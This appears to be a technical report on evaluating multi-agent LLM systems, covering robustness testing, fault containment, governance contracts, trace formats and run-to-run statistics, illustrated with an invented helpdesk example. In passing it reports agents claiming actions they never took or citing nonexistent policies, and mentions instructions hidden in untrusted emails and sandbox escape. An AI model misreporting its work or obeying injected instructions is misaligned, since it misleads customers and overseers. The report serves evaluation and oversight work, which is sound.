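# Evaluating Utility, Robustness and Containment in Multi-Agent LLM Systems

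## What is measured, and why the final answer is not enough

A multi-agent LLM system is software in which two or more agents, each built on a large language model, exchange messages or share a memory to do a task. Organisations already use agents to process documents, answer customers and write code, and have begun to connect them to one another. To evaluate such a system, an engineer runs it many times, records what every agent did, and checks whether the task got done, how much of that success remains when the system is disturbed, whether faults stopped before they spread, and whether the agents kept to the rules.

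Checking only the final answer takes less work, and it works tolerably well for one model answering one question. It works badly for a group of agents, because a run can leak a customer's address and still produce a right answer, or produce a wrong answer without raising an error.

### Agents, and who talks to whom

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, an analysis for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use "agent" only for systems that run in a loop, in which a model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as input. The steps usually involve tools, which are functions the agent can call, such as a database query or a command that sends an email. Each agent has its own working memory, and many systems add a shared memory that several agents read and write.

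Many systems also have an orchestrator, a component (often itself an agent) that divides the task and sends the parts to the agents. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), the orchestrator decides how to combine what the agents produce, whether to override them, whether memory carries over between rounds, and when to stop.

A system's topology is the pattern of which agents send messages to which. The simplest is a chain. For example, one agent reads a customer's email and extracts the order number, the next looks up the order, and a third writes the reply. The third agent never sees the email. If the first agent leaves out the customer's complaint that the parcel arrived broken, no later agent can restore it.

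In a hierarchy, an orchestrator assigns subtasks to worker agents and collects the results. To answer a question about a proposed merger, it might send one worker to the regulatory filings and another to the news, then write the answer from their reports. Kim and colleagues found that a hierarchy scored 0.631 on financial analysis, compared with 0.349 for a single agent. On a planning benchmark set in Minecraft, it scored 0.282, compared with 0.568 for a single agent. Their traces help explain the drop. A single agent builds a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the material and crafting the item. The team of agents had one agent research the recipe and another check an inventory that every agent could already see.

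Peers talk to each other directly, without a coordinator. For example, three agents might each answer a legal question, read the other two answers, and revise over several rounds until they agree. Independent agents each work on the task without communicating, and a final step combines their answers. In the version that Kim and colleagues tested, that step joined the outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. Using a majority vote instead would make it a different system, though it would still be called independent.

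Papers use the same names for different structures. Kim and colleagues use "flat" for any structure without an orchestrator. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, a study of communication faults, use "Flat" for one particular workflow, and they trace most of its advantage to a second route by which evidence could reach the agents that needed it. Findings about "centralised" systems also conflict. In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), errors saturated quickly in systems with a hub or dense links and built up more slowly in decentralised ones, whereas Kim and colleagues found that systems with a central check passed on fewer errors. Both findings probably hold for the systems tested, because a hub stops errors if it inspects what passes through it but spreads them to every agent if it only relays messages. A comparison therefore has to describe what the hub does as well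 as its position.

### Four questions about a run

The four properties answer different questions.

- Task utility: did the system do the task?
- Robustness: how much of its success survives a disturbance, such as a reworded request, a slow tool or a lost message?
- Containment: when something went wrong inside the run, did the system notice and deal with it before the damage spread?
- Governance adherence: did the agents stay within their permissions, the privacy rules and any required approvals?

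A single run can be enough to measure three of these. Measuring robustness takes at least two runs of the same task, one clean and one disturbed, because a failure after a disturbance might have happened without it.

The best-documented gap is between completing the task and following the rules. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, re-examined successes on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves airline and retail customers. Between 27% and 78% of the reported successes contained a violation, such as citing a policy that did not exist or claiming an action the agent never took. The study tested single agents and used a language model to grade them. Its six checks also cover whether the agent answered every question and respected the customer's stated wishes, so the range includes some poor service as well as strict rule-breaking.

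Other benchmarks also show a gap between completing a task and meeting its requirements. In *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026), one single-agent baseline completed 88.5% of tasks, but its compliance rate was 72.1%. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) covers 1,030 traces from seven agent frameworks and identifies 170 confirmed cases, about one in six, in which code passed its unit tests but missed a security requirement.

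A run can also follow every rule and still fail its task. *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu, 2026) distinguishes task failure from contract failure, where a contract is a condition that a program can check against the run. For example, a support system that needs to tell a customer about a refund might correctly decline to email them because they have opted out of messages, then stop without trying another channel. It has violated no contract, but the customer still doesn't know about the refund. A system that refused all work would score perfectly on compliance, so a compliance score alone is not enough to evaluate a system.

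In their fault study, Zhou and colleagues tested robustness by deliberately disrupting messages between agents. On their administrative tasks, the sequential and hierarchical workflows still succeeded in 34.7% to 75.9% of runs when a tool result failed to arrive. Both fell to zero when the lost message was instead the evidence on its way to the agent that checks or decides. The Flat workflow kept 94.4% to 100% under that same loss. An evaluator who tested only undisturbed runs, or only the loss of tool results, would miss this drop to zero.

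Containment and task success also don't always occur together. Of the 15,882 faults that Zhou and colleagues successfully applied, 1,457 had a recorded effect on later steps, but the run still succeeded. Some of those systems may have caught the problem and repaired it. Others may have been lucky, as when a verifier accepts evidence with a missing field that turns out not to matter. The final answer looks the same in both cases. A system can also contain a fault without finishing the task, for example when a shipping service times out and the agent notices, retries, and hands the customer to a human.

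Checking error logs as well as the final answer is still not enough, because some faults raise no error when they occur. Of the 8,335 failed runs for which Zhou and colleagues had complete detection records, 20.7% were silent failures, meaning that the run continued after the fault with no immediate signal and failed later. The silent share reached 76.2% when a message arrived with part of its content missing. Such a message was still well-formed, so it triggered no error. In *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, faulty runs also often finished without any hard error.

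These cases are a reason not to combine all the measurements into one score. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) report a separate score for each dimension because a high capability score can hide weak safety in an average. If a decision requires a weighted total, they want the evaluator to declare the weights before scoring.

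Containment in this report means fault containment, which concerns errors that spread from one agent to another. In AI safety, the word also often means confining an agent to a sandbox, a closed environment from which its code and web requests cannot reach anything important. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) lists sandboxed execution, human confirmation and stronger verification as protections for high-impact actions. Even in a perfectly sealed sandbox, a wrong delivery date can pass through five agents. An agent can also escape a sandbox without any factual errors in its messages.

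### What goes wrong inside a run

The usual reference for how these systems fail is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). Six expert annotators closely read 150 traces, which are records of runs, and this work yielded 14 failure modes. Three annotators then agreed on the labels at κ = 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. To cover more runs, the team had a language model label over 1,600 traces from seven frameworks. Its agreement with the human labels was somewhat lower, at 0.77.

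The failure modes fall into three categories. System design issues include an agent that disobeys the task specification or repeats a finished step. Inter-agent misalignment covers an agent that withholds information another agent needs, ignores what another agent told it, or continues when it should have asked for clarification. Task verification covers cases where no agent checks the result properly or the check lets a wrong result through. Many of these failures may not show in the final answer; for example, an agent that ignored another agent's warning may still guess right.

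Topology seems to affect which failures occur. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) tested whether topology and MAST labels were independent and found χ² = 409.9, far larger than chance would produce. Layered pipelines had an excess of withheld information and ignored input, as one would expect where information only passes forward. On shared blackboards, a form of common memory, later readers silently reinterpreted what earlier agents had meant. Frameworks differ in more than topology, so the test alone doesn't prove that topology is the cause, though the pattern held qualitatively in two further collections of traces.

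MAST has limits as a general taxonomy of failures. Its traces came from models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, which are several generations old, and the mix of failures may well have changed since. The agents in each system also shared an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that some failure modes, including step repetition and lost conversation history, depend on this shared setup and don't arise when each agent holds its own context. Other teams may also find it hard to match MAST's inter-annotator agreement of 0.88. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators reached only 0.62 when choosing one primary category from four derived from MAST. The tasks differ, but a new team should probably plan for agreement closer to 0.62.

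### One run as a formal object

To put all four questions to the same evidence, Paduraru and colleagues write a run as

τ = Exec(*x*, *κ*, *z*, *δ*)

Here τ is the trace, the ordered record of messages, actions, tool results and memory changes. The task is *x*. The configuration *κ* is everything the evaluator fixes before the run: models, roles, topology, tools, contracts and governance policy. The seed *z* stands for the randomness. Language models choose words partly by chance and some tools behave unpredictably, so the same task under the same configuration can go differently each time. The perturbation schedule *δ* specifies what the evaluator disturbs and at which step. An empty schedule gives a clean run.

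If two runs share *x*, *κ* and *z* but differ in *δ*, the difference between their traces reflects the disturbance, plus any randomness the seed doesn't control. If only *κ* differs, the difference reflects the configuration. The trace has to be the object of study because the final answer doesn't preserve the order of events. A fault enters at some step, an agent notices it or doesn't at a later one, and a forbidden action may happen between the two.

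Paduraru and colleagues define measurements for all four properties over this one record, but they report no empirical study and say one is still under way. The evidence therefore comes from separate studies with their own tasks, models and definitions, so their percentages are rarely directly comparable. For example, Zhou and colleagues use "silent failure" to mean a failed run that gave no warning, while *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* uses it to mean insecure code that passes its tests.

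### The helpdesk example

The worked calculations use an invented helpdesk system, so none of its numbers are findings. The system's outline follows a scenario that Paduraru and colleagues use to motivate their framework. The helpdesk receives an email from a customer. The email is untrusted because it could contain anything, including instructions aimed at the agents. The helpdesk looks up the customer in an internal database, queries a shipping company's service, drafts a reply and updates the support ticket.

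Configuration A is a chain of five agents, one for each step. Each agent sees only what the previous one passed on, and actions take effect as soon as an agent issues them.

Configuration B keeps the same five agents, but the shipping service's original response goes into shared memory as well as down the chain, so the drafting agent has a second way to get the evidence. It also adds a mediator between the agents and the outside world, which allows, rewrites or blocks each proposed action before it takes effect. For example, if a draft contains another customer's phone number, the mediator can remove the number or stop the reply.

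Suppose the shipping agent's message reaches the drafting agent without the delivery date. Under A, the drafting agent has to write without the date or make one up, while under B it can find the date in shared memory if it checks there. But if the shipping service returns an outdated record, the message and shared memory will contain the same wrong date, and the mediator will let the reply through unless one of its rules covers stale records.

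Each configuration handles 100 tasks with 5 seeds per task, for 500 runs per condition. Clean runs of A and B total 1,000, and each disturbance tested on both adds another 1,000.

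## Designing the comparison of configurations

Configuration B of the helpdesk adds both shared memory and a mediator to A, so if B does better, the evaluator can't tell which change helped. The evaluator can fix this by adding two more configurations, one with only the shared memory and one with only the mediator. This is a factorial design, in which every setting of one factor occurs with every setting of the other. It doubles the clean runs from 1,000 to 2,000, but it also shows whether the two changes interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on whether the other is present.

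### Sampling the tasks

Paduraru and colleagues divide the tasks into four categories and take the same number from each, so that no category dominates the average. For the helpdesk, they might look like this:

- Tool use: find an order and tell the customer where the parcel is.
- Multi-step planning: arrange a refund that needs several agents and an approval.
- Policy-constrained: deal with a complaint from a customer who has opted out of email.
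- Misuse: respond to someone who asks for another customer's address, where the right outcome is a refusal.

They also want every task to include some untrusted text and at least one tool that could realistically fail. Otherwise, an evaluator won't be able to inject a timeout into some tasks, and the disturbed runs will cover a different set of tasks from the clean ones.

Splitting the test set equally among categories overrepresents rare cases. If one email in a thousand is an attempt at misuse but a quarter of the test tasks are, the average success rate won't match what customers experience. It's better to report each category separately, then weight the categories by their share of real traffic if a decision requires one overall figure. Splitting 100 tasks into four categories of 25 also makes the uncertainty for each category about twice as large as for the whole set.

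Existing benchmarks can supply some of the tasks. Paduraru and colleagues suggest benchmarks including GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants, and AgentDojo, which tests agents against malicious instructions hidden in their data. The evaluator has to replace the benchmark's tools with the real ones, translate its actions into those the system can take, and match its privacy and consent rules to the organisation's. After these changes, the system's scores can't be fairly compared with the benchmark's published scores.

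### What varies and what stays fixed

Everything not under study should stay the same, including model versions, tools, retry limits, timeouts and the grader. Timeouts are easy to overlook. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) counted any query that ran past 120 seconds as a wrong answer. Under that rule, a chain of five agents could score lower than a single agent just because it is slower.

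Prompts are harder to hold fixed because a hierarchy needs instructions for each role and a single agent doesn't, and this difference can greatly affect the results. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach et al., 2026) varied five parts of a single coding agent's configuration: the information it received, whether it reasoned in writing, how strongly the prompt told it to check its work, its time limit, and the size of its model. Information had the largest effect on all three tasks where the paper ranked these factors. It moved the average score by 1.5 to 1.9 times the standard deviation of repeated runs, compared with 0.2 to 1.3 times for model size. So if a hierarchy's role prompts explain where to find the delivery date and the single agent's prompt doesn't, the comparison may mostly measure the effect of that hint. Every configuration should receive the same facts, even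 if they are divided among different agents.

The comparison also needs a single-agent baseline, which for the helpdesk is one agent with all the tools and instructions. Without it, a team might pick the better of two multi-agent systems when one agent would have beaten both. On Kim and colleagues' Minecraft benchmark, a single agent beat the hierarchy.

The single-agent baseline should have as much compute as the team of agents, because extra attempts alone can raise a score substantially. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), one coding agent solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt, but 52.9% when a task counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. If a team of five agents scored 45%, it would beat the single-attempt score, but the gain may come only from the extra compute. However, 52.9% is too high a baseline, because a deployed system has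 to pick an answer without being told which attempt is right. It is fairer to let the single agent use the same compute as the team to draft, check and revise, and then grade the one answer it submits.

Equal compute can mean equal tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), equal cost or equal time, and the choice affects which configuration performs best. For example, agents that work in parallel do well under a time limit. More compute doesn't always help. Wiedmann and colleagues found that extra time lowered the average score of their smallest model. It therefore makes sense to run the baseline twice, once with its usual compute and once with as much as the team uses.

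### Operating conditions and governance variants

Paduraru and colleagues propose running each task under three conditions: clean, fault injection and worst case. In fault-injection runs, the evaluator makes a tool, a document search or the shared memory fail in a specified way, such as a timeout, a partial response or an outdated record. In worst-case runs, a search procedure with a fixed limit on how much it can change looks for small disturbances that make the system break a contract.

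The search has to be equally thorough for every configuration. If an evaluator tries 200 disturbances on A and only 20 on B, B will look more robust than it is. The search can also pick out a disturbance that merely coincided with a run that would have failed anyway. Paduraru and colleagues penalise disturbances whose effects don't repeat, and an evaluator can also rerun the worst ones with new seeds. The evaluator should keep the resulting success rate separate from the fault-injection results, since it describes the worst case found and not how often failures occur.

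Matching each disturbed run with a clean run of the same task, configuration and seed controls for task difficulty, but some randomness remains. Bjarnason and colleagues found that output still varied with the temperature set to zero, which in theory removes chance from a model's choice of words. Rounding errors and the way servers group requests caused the variation. In one case, two runs were identical for 93 tokens before their wording differed slightly. In one run, the model then searched a single file and put its code in the wrong place, while in the other it searched a whole directory and solved the task.

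For the invented helpdesk, a short calculation shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that A succeeds in 78% of clean runs and that runs of the same task have a correlation of 0.5. A correlation of 0 would mean that two runs of one task are no more alike than runs of different tasks, and 1 would mean that each task either always succeeds or always fails. If the seed controls nothing, the chance that one clean run succeeds and a second one fails is

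(1 − 0.5) × 0.78 × 0.22 ≈ 0.086.

Dividing by 0.78 gives 11%, so about one in nine clean successes would fail on a repeat with no disturbance. An evaluator who ignored this would blame a harmless disturbance for those failures. The five clean seeds per task provide the pairs needed to measure this background rate.

Paduraru and colleagues also propose comparing four governance variants:

- No governance: as in configuration A.
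- Mediator: as in configuration B.
- Mediator with per-agent permissions: each agent can use only certain services, with certain parameters.
- Mediator with risk-based routing: after recent violations, actions go through stricter checks or to a verifier or a human.

To find out what permissions or routing adds, the evaluator should compare the variant that has it with the plain mediator, since a comparison against the configuration without governance would include the mediator's own effect. The list has no variant with both, so it can't show whether routing still helps once permissions are tight. A team that plans to deploy both should test that combination too.

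Routing also creates a problem for repeated runs because it depends on what the agents did earlier. If a violation on one task leads to stricter checks on the next, the two results are no longer independent. The evaluator can reset the history before each task, or treat a whole sequence of tasks as one observation.

### How fast the design grows

The number of runs in a full factorial design grows quickly. Zhou and colleagues' communication-fault study used 100 tasks, 3 models, 3 topologies, 7 conditions and 3 repetitions, for a total of 18,900 runs. Adding the four governance variants would raise that to 75,600, and using five repetitions instead of three would raise it further to 126,000, so most teams will have to cut some part of the design.

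| Design | Runs | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Full design | 18,900 | Nothing |
| 50 tasks instead of 100 | 9,450 | Precision about new tasks |
| 1 repetition instead of 3 | 6,300 | Any measure of consistency, and the background failure rate for matched pairs |
| 1 model instead of 3 | 6,300 | Whether the other effects depend on the model |
| One factor at a time from a reference configuration | 3,300 | All interactions |

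Evaluators who change one factor at a time need fewer runs, but they can get the direction of an effect wrong. In one of Wiedmann and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to estimate the distances of galaxies using a specialist model. When the agent got no extra information, raising its time limit from 5 to 20 minutes lowered its average score from −0.43 to −0.71, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. When the prompt explained how to call the specialist model, the same increase raised the score from −0.61 to −0.38. An evaluator who tested time limits only without that explanation would conclude that more time lowers the score.

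Testing only one model is also risky. Information had the largest effect for all the open-weight models in this study, but for Claude Sonnet 5 the time limit mattered more.

Which interactions to keep depends on the question. For faults in multi-agent systems, the interaction between topology and fault type is probably the most important, since Zhou and colleagues found a fault that reduced two workflows' performance to zero and barely affected a third. I would test every topology under every fault and save runs by covering models less fully.

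A fractional design saves some runs without dropping whole factors. Adding three governance variants to the three models and three topologies would make 27 combinations. The team can run just 9 of them, chosen so that each pairing of model with topology, model with variant, and topology with variant occurs once. With 7 conditions, 100 tasks and 3 repetitions, this again comes to 18,900 runs. The drawback is that the design confounds the effect of governance with the interaction between model and topology. If one model works badly in a hierarchy, for example, this may look like an effect of the mediator. The design is good for narrowing down the options, and the team can then run a full comparison on the few that remain.

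Another way to save runs is to test every configuration without faults first and drop the weakest before injecting any. This could discard a configuration that is mediocre without faults but very robust to them, so only those that are far behind should be dropped.

### How much results vary from run to run

Three of the four main studies of this variation tested single agents or single models, so their numbers are only a rough guide to multi-agent systems.

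Bjarnason and colleagues ran the largest of these studies. They combined three models, two agent programs and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on 500 coding tasks, for 60,000 runs. The gap between the best and worst scores in ten identical repeats was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. One agent's score, for example, ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%. An improvement of two or three points reported from a single run could therefore easily be chance. These agents solved between 16% and 64% of tasks, and the score of a system that solves nearly all of them would have less room to vary.

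Mustahsan and colleagues measured how much of the variation comes from the tasks and how much from the runs. They repeated most questions 64 times and calculated the intraclass correlation, the share of total variance that comes from differences between tasks. The helpdesk calculation uses the same measure. On GAIA, it ranged from 0.304 for GPT-4o on the hardest questions to 0.774 for GPT-5 on the easiest, both with web search. On FRAMES, a set of questions that require combining several documents, it ranged from 0.496 to 0.735 across eight systems.

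They treat a low correlation between runs of the same task as a sign of an unreliable agent. A low correlation also means that each repeat adds more information to an estimate of the average, because the runs often disagree.

Wiedmann and colleagues also report an intraclass correlation, but theirs groups runs by configuration instead of by task. They tested 432 configurations on each of four tasks, with five runs per configuration. Among runs that made a genuine attempt, about 54% of the variance in scores came from repeating the same configuration, and 46% came from differences between configurations. The variation between repeated runs is a good reason not to trust a single run of each configuration, but the 46% can't be used as the correlation between runs of the same task in the helpdesk calculation.

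About 19% of their runs also timed out and got no score. Averaging only the runs that finished can make a configuration look better or worse, depending on which runs drop out. For a success rate, it's simplest to count unfinished runs as failures.

*MAESTRO* is the only one of the four to study multi-agent systems. It covers 12 systems with at least 20 runs each, and compares which agents called each other and in what order. Across runs of the same system, the set of calls was fairly stable, with an average similarity of 0.86 out of 1, but the order was less stable, at 0.65. A travel planner whose agents took turns in a fixed rotation scored 1.0 on both, so part of this variation depends on how the system is designed.

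*MAESTRO* also found that architecture affected resource use and the pattern of calls more than the choice of model did. When the models were swapped, the order of calls stayed almost the same in a document-retrieval system (similarity of 0.97) but changed a lot in a system that plans and then executes (0.47). The evidence that architecture matters more is weaker for accuracy. The retrieval system averaged 70.6% and the planning system 48.3%, but median accuracy also differed by 16 points between GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, and the retrieval system may have suited the questions better. The retrieval system was also much cheaper, at a median of $0.0010 per task compared with $0.0126, so higher spending did not bring higher accuracy here.

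These similarity scores describe the calls, not how often two runs of the same task succeed or fail together, so a team will need a small pilot to estimate that for its own system. The formula that Mustahsan and colleagues use tends to give estimates that are too high when there are few repeats, because it counts some run-to-run noise as variance between tasks. For GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, the estimate fell from 0.428 with two repeats to 0.304 with 64.

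### The interval for configuration A

Suppose that configuration A of the helpdesk succeeds in 390 of its 500 clean runs, or 78%. If all 500 runs were independent, the standard error would be

√(0.78 × 0.22 / 500) ≈ 0.0185,

and the 95% confidence interval would be 1.96 times that, or about 3.6 points either way.

But the 500 runs cover only 100 tasks. If A fails a task because the email is confusing, it will probably fail again with a different seed, so the second failure adds little information. The design effect measures how much this inflates the variance. With *m* runs per task and a correlation of *ρ* between them, it is

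1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* = 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3.

The interval widens by a factor of √3, to about ±6.3 points. The 500 runs give about as much precision as 167 independent ones. The interval would be ±5.4 points with the lowest GAIA correlation above and ±7.3 points with the highest.

Paduraru and colleagues propose Wilson intervals for success rates. The Wilson formula works better than the simple formula when a rate is close to 0% or 100%, but it assumes independent runs. For 390 successes in 500 runs, it gives an interval of about 74% to 81%, which is too narrow because the runs aren't independent. With 167 effective runs, the interval is about 71% to 84%.

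The gap can be much larger when there are many repeats. Mustahsan and colleagues tested GPT-5 with web search on 50 FRAMES questions, 64 times each, and it got 77.3% right. They also give a formula that pools all the runs, which would put the interval at about 1.5 points either way. The interval they published runs from 68.9% to 85.8%, more than five times as wide, because the 3,200 runs cover only 50 different questions.

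The right interval also depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Most deployment decisions concern how A would do on new tasks of the same kind, for which the interval is 6.3 points either way. If the evaluator wants to know how A would do on the same 100 tasks if it ran them again, only the run-to-run noise matters, and the interval is about 2.6 points. The pooled figure of 3.6 is not the right interval for either purpose.

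For measures that aren't simple proportions, such as tokens per success, Paduraru and colleagues propose a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data. They draw individual runs, so it has the same problem. The repair is to draw whole tasks:

1. Draw 100 tasks at random from the original 100, allowing the same task to come up more than once.
2. For each one, keep all five of its runs, along with any matched disturbed runs.
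3. Recalculate the measure.
4. Repeat this several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

If the design fixes the number of tasks per category, each new sample should keep those numbers. The method also works poorly for rare events. If A never leaks an address in 500 runs, every new sample will also contain no leaks, and the interval will run from zero to zero. The evaluator can instead count the tasks that produced a leak and use an exact binomial interval. If none of 100 tasks produced a leak, the share of tasks that would produce one within five runs could still be as high as 3.6%.

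For a fixed number of runs, adding tasks usually narrows the interval more than repeating the same ones. With 500 runs and a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same task, the interval for A would be ±3.6 points with 500 tasks run once, ±6.3 with 100 tasks run five times, and ±8.5 with 50 tasks run ten times. Some repeats are still necessary to measure consistency, and good tasks take time to write.

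### Detecting a 3-point difference

A power calculation tells the evaluator how much data it takes to detect a difference of a given size. The usual target is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. Bjarnason and colleagues give a formula for the number of complete passes through the benchmark that each agent needs:

*n* ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × *σ* / Δ)²

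At the median standard deviation of 1.5 points in the score between passes, detecting a 3-point difference takes 4 passes, a 2-point difference takes 9, and a 1-point difference takes 36.

Their benchmark has 500 tasks, so each pass averages out a lot of noise. The helpdesk has only 100, and under the same assumptions as before, *σ* is about 2.9 points. Detecting a 3-point difference would then take 15 passes, or 1,500 runs per configuration. Even this would only establish a difference on those 100 tasks.

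To show that B is 3 points better on new tasks, the team needs more tasks. If A and B each ran on their own separate set, with five runs per task, each would need about 1,800 tasks. Running both on the same tasks reduces the number needed, because a hard task lowers both scores, and much of that effect cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. Assuming the two configurations' success rates have a correlation of 0.8 across tasks, about 600 shared tasks are enough. With only 100 shared tasks, the smallest difference the team could reliably detect is about 7 points, and unlimited repeats would only lower that to about 5.

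The statistical test has to use the pairing too. With one run per task, Mustahsan and colleagues recommend McNemar's test, which looks only at the tasks where the two configurations disagree. Suppose that B alone succeeds on 10 of the 100 tasks and A alone succeeds on 7. The test statistic is

(|10 − 7| − 1)² / (10 + 7) ≈ 0.24,

far below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The 3-point lead could easily be chance. With five runs per task, feeding all 500 pairs into this test would repeat the mistake of treating them as independent. Instead, the evaluator can calculate the difference in success rate for each task and bootstrap over tasks.

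Large designs also produce false alarms simply because they involve many tests. The 3 models and 3 topologies make 9 configurations, which form 36 pairs, and testing every pair under 7 conditions makes 252 comparisons. If no configuration were better than any other, about 13 comparisons would still be significant at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.0002 here. Holm's method is a little less strict and still limits the chance of even one false alarm to 5%. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/252, the next with 0.05/251, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. For exploratory work, the Benjamini–Hochberg method may be more useful, since it limits the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant.

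It's usually better to choose a few main comparisons before running anything and label the rest as exploratory. For the helpdesk, the team might compare A and B once on each of the four properties. With a Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/4 = 0.0125, detecting a 3-point difference in task success would take about 850 shared tasks instead of 600.

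## Recording each run and checking it against contracts

The clean runs of A and B alone add up to 1,000, too many for a person to read closely. A program has to do most of the checking, so it needs a record of each run in a fixed format and a list of conditions to test.

### The Message-Action Trace

Paduraru and colleagues call their format the Message-Action Trace. It has one record per step, where a step is one action by one agent, such as sending a message, calling a tool, writing to memory or ending the run. Each record has nine fields:

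*r*ₜ = ⟨*t*, *i*ₜ, role(*i*ₜ), *ŝ*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ₊₁, provₜ, *I*ₜ, verdictₜ⟩

To fill one in for the invented helpdesk, suppose a customer asks configuration A when her parcel will arrive. The shipping service gives 14 May, but the shipping agent's message to the drafting agent omits the date. At step 6, the drafting agent emails the customer anyway and promises delivery on 12 May.

| Field | What it holds | Record for step 6 (illustration) |
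|---|---|---|
| Step, *t* | Position in the run | 6 |
| Acting agent, *i*ₜ | Which agent acted | Agent 4 |
| Role | That agent's assigned job | Draft and send replies |
| State summary, *ŝ*ₜ | IDs, hashes and counters, not the full state | Ticket open; 2 items of unresolved work |
| Action, *a*ₜ | What the agent did | Sent an email: "Your parcel will arrive on 12 May" |
| Observation, *o*ₜ₊₁ | What came back | The mail service accepted the email |
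| Provenance, provₜ | Links between claims and evidence | Email derived from the message at step 5; no source for "12 May" |
| Contracts checked, *I*ₜ | Step contracts for this type of action | Least privilege; no other customer's personal data |
| Verdict | Pass or fail, violated contracts, severity, response | Fail; verify before acting; hard; no response |

An ordinary log would show that the email went out. The provenance field also shows that the promised date had no source.

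### Three contracts and a short trace

A step contract is a yes-or-no test on one record, while a trace contract tests the whole run or the run so far. The type of action determines which step contracts apply. For example, a tool call triggers a permission check, and a final reply triggers checks for unsupported claims and personal data. Paduraru and colleagues provide three templates for teams to fill in with their own tools and limits.

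The **verify-before-acting** contract requires a verification step within the *h* steps before an agent makes any external call with side effects. For the helpdesk, suppose the drafting agent has a tool that checks a draft against the shipping service's response. The contract covers emails and refunds, and *h* is 2.

**Least privilege.** Each agent *i* has a set *K*ᵢ of permitted services and parameters. An action passes only if the acting agent's set contains everything the action requires, i.e. cap(*a*ₜ) ⊆ *K*ᵢₜ. The helpdesk's ticket agent may only read and write tickets.

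**Progress.** The monitor counts unresolved work:

Φ = unresolved subtasks + pending approvals + active retries.

This count must fall at least once in every window of *w* steps, unless the run ends. For the helpdesk, *w* is 3.

Least privilege is a step contract. The other two are trace contracts because checking them requires more than one record. The helpdesk writes violations of both kinds into the verdict field. Φ starts at 5, counting one for each agent's subtask.

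| Step | Agent | What happened | Φ after the step | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intake | Passed on the order number | 4 | |
| 2 | Customer lookup | Found the customer's record | 3 | |
| 3 | Shipping | Called the shipping service, which timed out | 4 | |
| 4 | Shipping | Retried and got the date, 14 May | 2 | |
| 5 | Shipping | Sent the drafting agent a message without the date | 2 | |
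| 6 | Drafting | Emailed the customer, promising 12 May | 1 | Verify before acting |
| 7 | Ticket | Wrote "due 12 May" in the customer database | 1 | Least privilege |
| 8 | Ticket | Closed the ticket | 0 | |

The drafting agent is responsible for the first violation, at step 6, because it sent an email without a check at step 4 or 5. Paduraru and colleagues propose reporting how the step of the first violation and the responsible agent are distributed across many runs. This would show whether violations tend to start during planning or later, when agents use tools.

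The progress contract holds throughout, because Φ falls at least once in any three consecutive steps. If the shipping service had also timed out at steps 4 and 5, Φ would have stayed at 4 and the contract would have failed at step 5. The usefulness of that warning depends on *w*, since a short window treats ordinary retries as a stall. The template also misses some real stalls. If two agents keep opening and closing the same subtask, Φ still falls in every window, so the contract holds. Requiring Φ to reach a new low in each window would catch this, but it would also flag runs where adding subtasks partway through is justified.

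The "verify before acting" contract also has a gap, because it only requires that a verification step happened. An agent could check one draft and send another, or send a draft that failed the check. A safer contract would require that the check passed and that the sent text matches the checked text.

Paduraru and colleagues count a run as a contract failure only if it violates a trace contract. If the drafting agent had checked its email, the ticket agent's write to the customer database would still appear in the trace, but the run would not count as a failure. A team can fix this by adding a trace contract that fails whenever a serious step contract does.

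### Why the first violation need not be the cause

The customer got the wrong date partly because the shipping agent left the date out of its message at step 5, but no contract covered the contents of that message. If the team adds a step contract that requires a date in every shipping message, the first violation moves to step 5 and the shipping agent becomes the responsible agent. The run hasn't changed, so the agent identified as responsible depends partly on which contracts the team wrote.

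The violation at step 6 may also not have affected the answer. If the message had included the date, the drafting agent could have skipped the check and still told the customer the right day.

To find the cause, an evaluator has to change one thing and see whether the outcome changes. Rerunning the whole task is a poor way to do this, because the earlier agents may also behave differently the second time. Han (2026), in *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?*, avoids this by freezing a run just before a chosen rule takes effect. The run then continues in three branches: one unchanged, one with the rule broken and one with the rule restored.

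In one of Han's tasks, a team of agents must choose among several verdicts, including BETA and DELTA. Two independent reports support BETA with a weight of 2 each. Two reports support DELTA with a weight of 3 each, but they are copies of the same news story, so the rule is to count them once. BETA should therefore win 4 to 3. In the broken branch, the step that admits evidence counted both copies, which put DELTA ahead 6 to 4. The system still answered BETA, because the agent that combined the reports detected the duplication and corrected for it.

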